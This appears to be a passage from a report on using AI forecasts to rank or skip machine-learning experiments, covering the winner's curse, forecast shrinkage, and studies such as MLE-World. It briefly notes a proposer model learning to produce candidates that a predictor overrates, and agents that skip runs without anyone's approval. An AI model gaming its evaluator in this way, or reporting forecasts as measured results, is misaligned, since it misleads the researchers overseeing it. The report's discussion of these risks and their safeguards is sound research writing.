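Forecasting more candidates still produces a better idea on average, but the laboratory shouldn't trust the predicted value for the top candidate.

Whether the overestimate matters depends on the decision. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates choosing the best option from estimating its value. A laboratory that has already decided to run one idea only needs the forecast to rank the best one first, so the error in that idea's predicted value doesn't matter. If the laboratory is deciding whether the winner beats the recipe already in use, or deserves 400 GPU-hours, the full error affects the decision.

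The problem is more serious when the scaffold looks for the safest candidate. If it forecasts the probability of harm for 100 training recipes and picks the recipe with the lowest forecast, that forecast is probably too low. This is one more reason to test the resulting model before release.

The simplest remedy is to shrink the forecasts. Multiplying Opus 5.5's forecasts by 0.80 would remove the overestimate on average for ideas like those in the study. A predictor that had averaged correctly over every theory would not need this, because the results of all the ideas given the same forecast would average out to that forecast. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues made a related argument, warning that optimising against an overconfident world model leads to "false treasures" that exist only in the model. They expect that tracking uncertainty over theories will prevent this.

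That argument depends on the predictor being calibrated for the candidates the search actually finds, which is much harder than being calibrated on average. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate, stable and calibrated, the historical data come from random assignment, and separate data are used for choosing and checking. The model's estimate for the chosen option is still close to the best possible result, while the real result is zero, because the search moved to a region with few data where the model was wrong. An experiment generator can likewise produce candidates that a predictor overrates, as the proposer learned to do in the study by Lin and colleagues.

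Running the leading candidates is the surer remedy, but each run is a noisy measurement, so the best of several results is also too high on average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* includes a case where a change makes a model worse by 1 unit, the size of the typical measurement error. About 16% of the time, the change will look like an improvement, and a loop that keeps every apparent improvement will accept it. In those cases, the measurement is too high by 1.53 units on average, so the change appears to improve the model by 0.53 units. The laboratory should therefore measure the winner again, with a new random seed and test questions that were not used to choose it.

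### Systems that order or skip runs

Bansal and colleagues concluded from the Kaggle study that forecasts can help decide which ideas to run first but "cannot yet replace running the experiments". Most working systems use forecasts in this limited way.

In the study by Wang and colleagues, the forecaster picked 3 of 16 candidates to run, skipping 81% of the runs. In an experiment that trained a model to write code by reinforcement learning, random picks fell short of the best available gain by 4.16 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 5 fell short by 2.20 points without records of earlier runs and by 0.83 with them. In a task to make a model run faster, the records reduced its shortfall from 3.60 to 2.53 tokens per second, but a simple program that copied the results of similar past experiments did better, at 1.62.

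Another simulation covered a longer project in one setting. In each of eight rounds, 16 new candidates arrived and the forecaster chose three of those available to run, for a total of 24 runs out of 128 candidates. When the forecaster started with 244 records from the same setting, the best gain after eight rounds was 15.8% higher than when it started with none. Experiments in that setting used about 18 GPU-hours each, so producing the 244 records would take roughly 4,400 GPU-hours, while skipping 104 candidates saves about 1,900. Forecasting therefore saves compute overall only if the laboratory reuses the records or already has them.

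The agent built by Zheng and colleagues alternates between predicting and checking. At each step, a coding model writes ten candidate programs and a language model compares them in pairs. The agent acts on a preference only when the language model's stated confidence reaches 0.7, and it runs only the top-ranked program. The researchers compared this agent with one that ran every program it wrote, on five scientific tasks with a 12-hour limit. The predicting agent reached its best performance in about a sixth of the time, explored 3.2 times as many programs, and raised the share of human competitors it beat by 6%.

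It did this although its forecasts often discarded the best program. In a separate ranking test, the language model put the best of two programs on top 61.3% of the time, the best of three 43.4% and the best of five 31.1%, where guessing would give 20%. The agent presumably still gained overall because it could consider many more programs in the time it saved. This approach suits a search for any program with a high score, but it would be a poor choice when researchers need the result of a particular run, as in the sycophancy comparison.

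In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further and used forecasts in place of some results. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 497,056 logged programs and their printed output. Given a new program, the installed software, a summary of the data and the time limit, the model predicts the whole printed output, including error messages and the validation score. Its prediction matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, compared with 41.1% for the better of two much larger language models without this training.

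The model begins each prediction by naming the type of error it expects, or none, and the probability it gives to that answer serves as its confidence. At each step of the search, a coding agent writes candidate programs and uses the predictions to select one. If the confidence is low, the system runs the program. Otherwise the agent treats the predicted output as real and writes its next version. The confidence threshold depends on how long the run is expected to take, much as the cost rule recommends. Programs that fail usually crash within seconds, so the system is more likely to run a program when the model predicts a crash than when it predicts a long, successful training job. The system never runs a program that the model expects to exceed the time limit.

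The next table gives average results on 17 Kaggle tasks, with three attempts at each. The percentile is the agent's position among human competitors, so higher is better.

| How the agent chooses a program | Hours of real running, without and with skipping | Percentile, without and with skipping |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts, runs everything | 9.94 | 45.4 |
| Revises one program using predicted output | 8.29, 5.68 | 51.3, 55.4 |
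| Takes the highest predicted score | 8.87, 5.98 | 50.2, 52.9 |
| Compares programs in pairs | 7.84, 5.14 | 47.1, 48.3 |
| Merges several programs into one | 7.93, 4.77 | 47.5, 52.1 |
| Adds a bonus for uncertain programs | 8.90, 6.22 | 52.1, 51.1 |

Skipping runs saved 30% to 40% of the running time. The agent's position fell in only one of the five versions, by about one percentile point, but most of the differences in position are smaller than their margins of error. A comparison with random skipping better shows what the confidence contributes. Skipping guided by confidence reached a similar final position to random skipping but used 19% less real running time.

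Some features of the test make the method look better than it is. The model had trained on all 17 tasks, although the programs were new. On three tasks left out of its training, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, still higher than that of the larger models. Its confidence is about the type of error, so it measures whether a program will finish, which is easier to predict than how well the result will behave. The model correctly predicted every syntax error, which is visible in the code, but only about 62% of the cases where a program ran out of time or was interrupted.

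In *MLE-World* and the system by Zheng and colleagues, the coding agent skips runs without anyone's approval and uses the forecast to write its next program. Both designs still protect the final answer. *MLE-World* always runs a program whose predicted score would be a new best, because the agent may submit only programs that have run. A laboratory could apply the same rule to its records by forbidding anyone to report a result that rests only on a forecast.

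These systems also have a hidden final test that exposes a bad submission regardless of earlier forecast errors. Alignment research often has no such test. If a forecast wrongly predicts that a recipe has no effect on sycophancy and the scaffold skips the run, no later score will reveal the mistake. A laboratory can compensate by doing a random sample of the skipped runs. If it checks 60 and every forecast was right, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of its skipped runs had wrong forecasts. In a project that has skipped 600 runs, this means doing a tenth of them, and the laboratory can also use the results to correct an average over the skipped runs.
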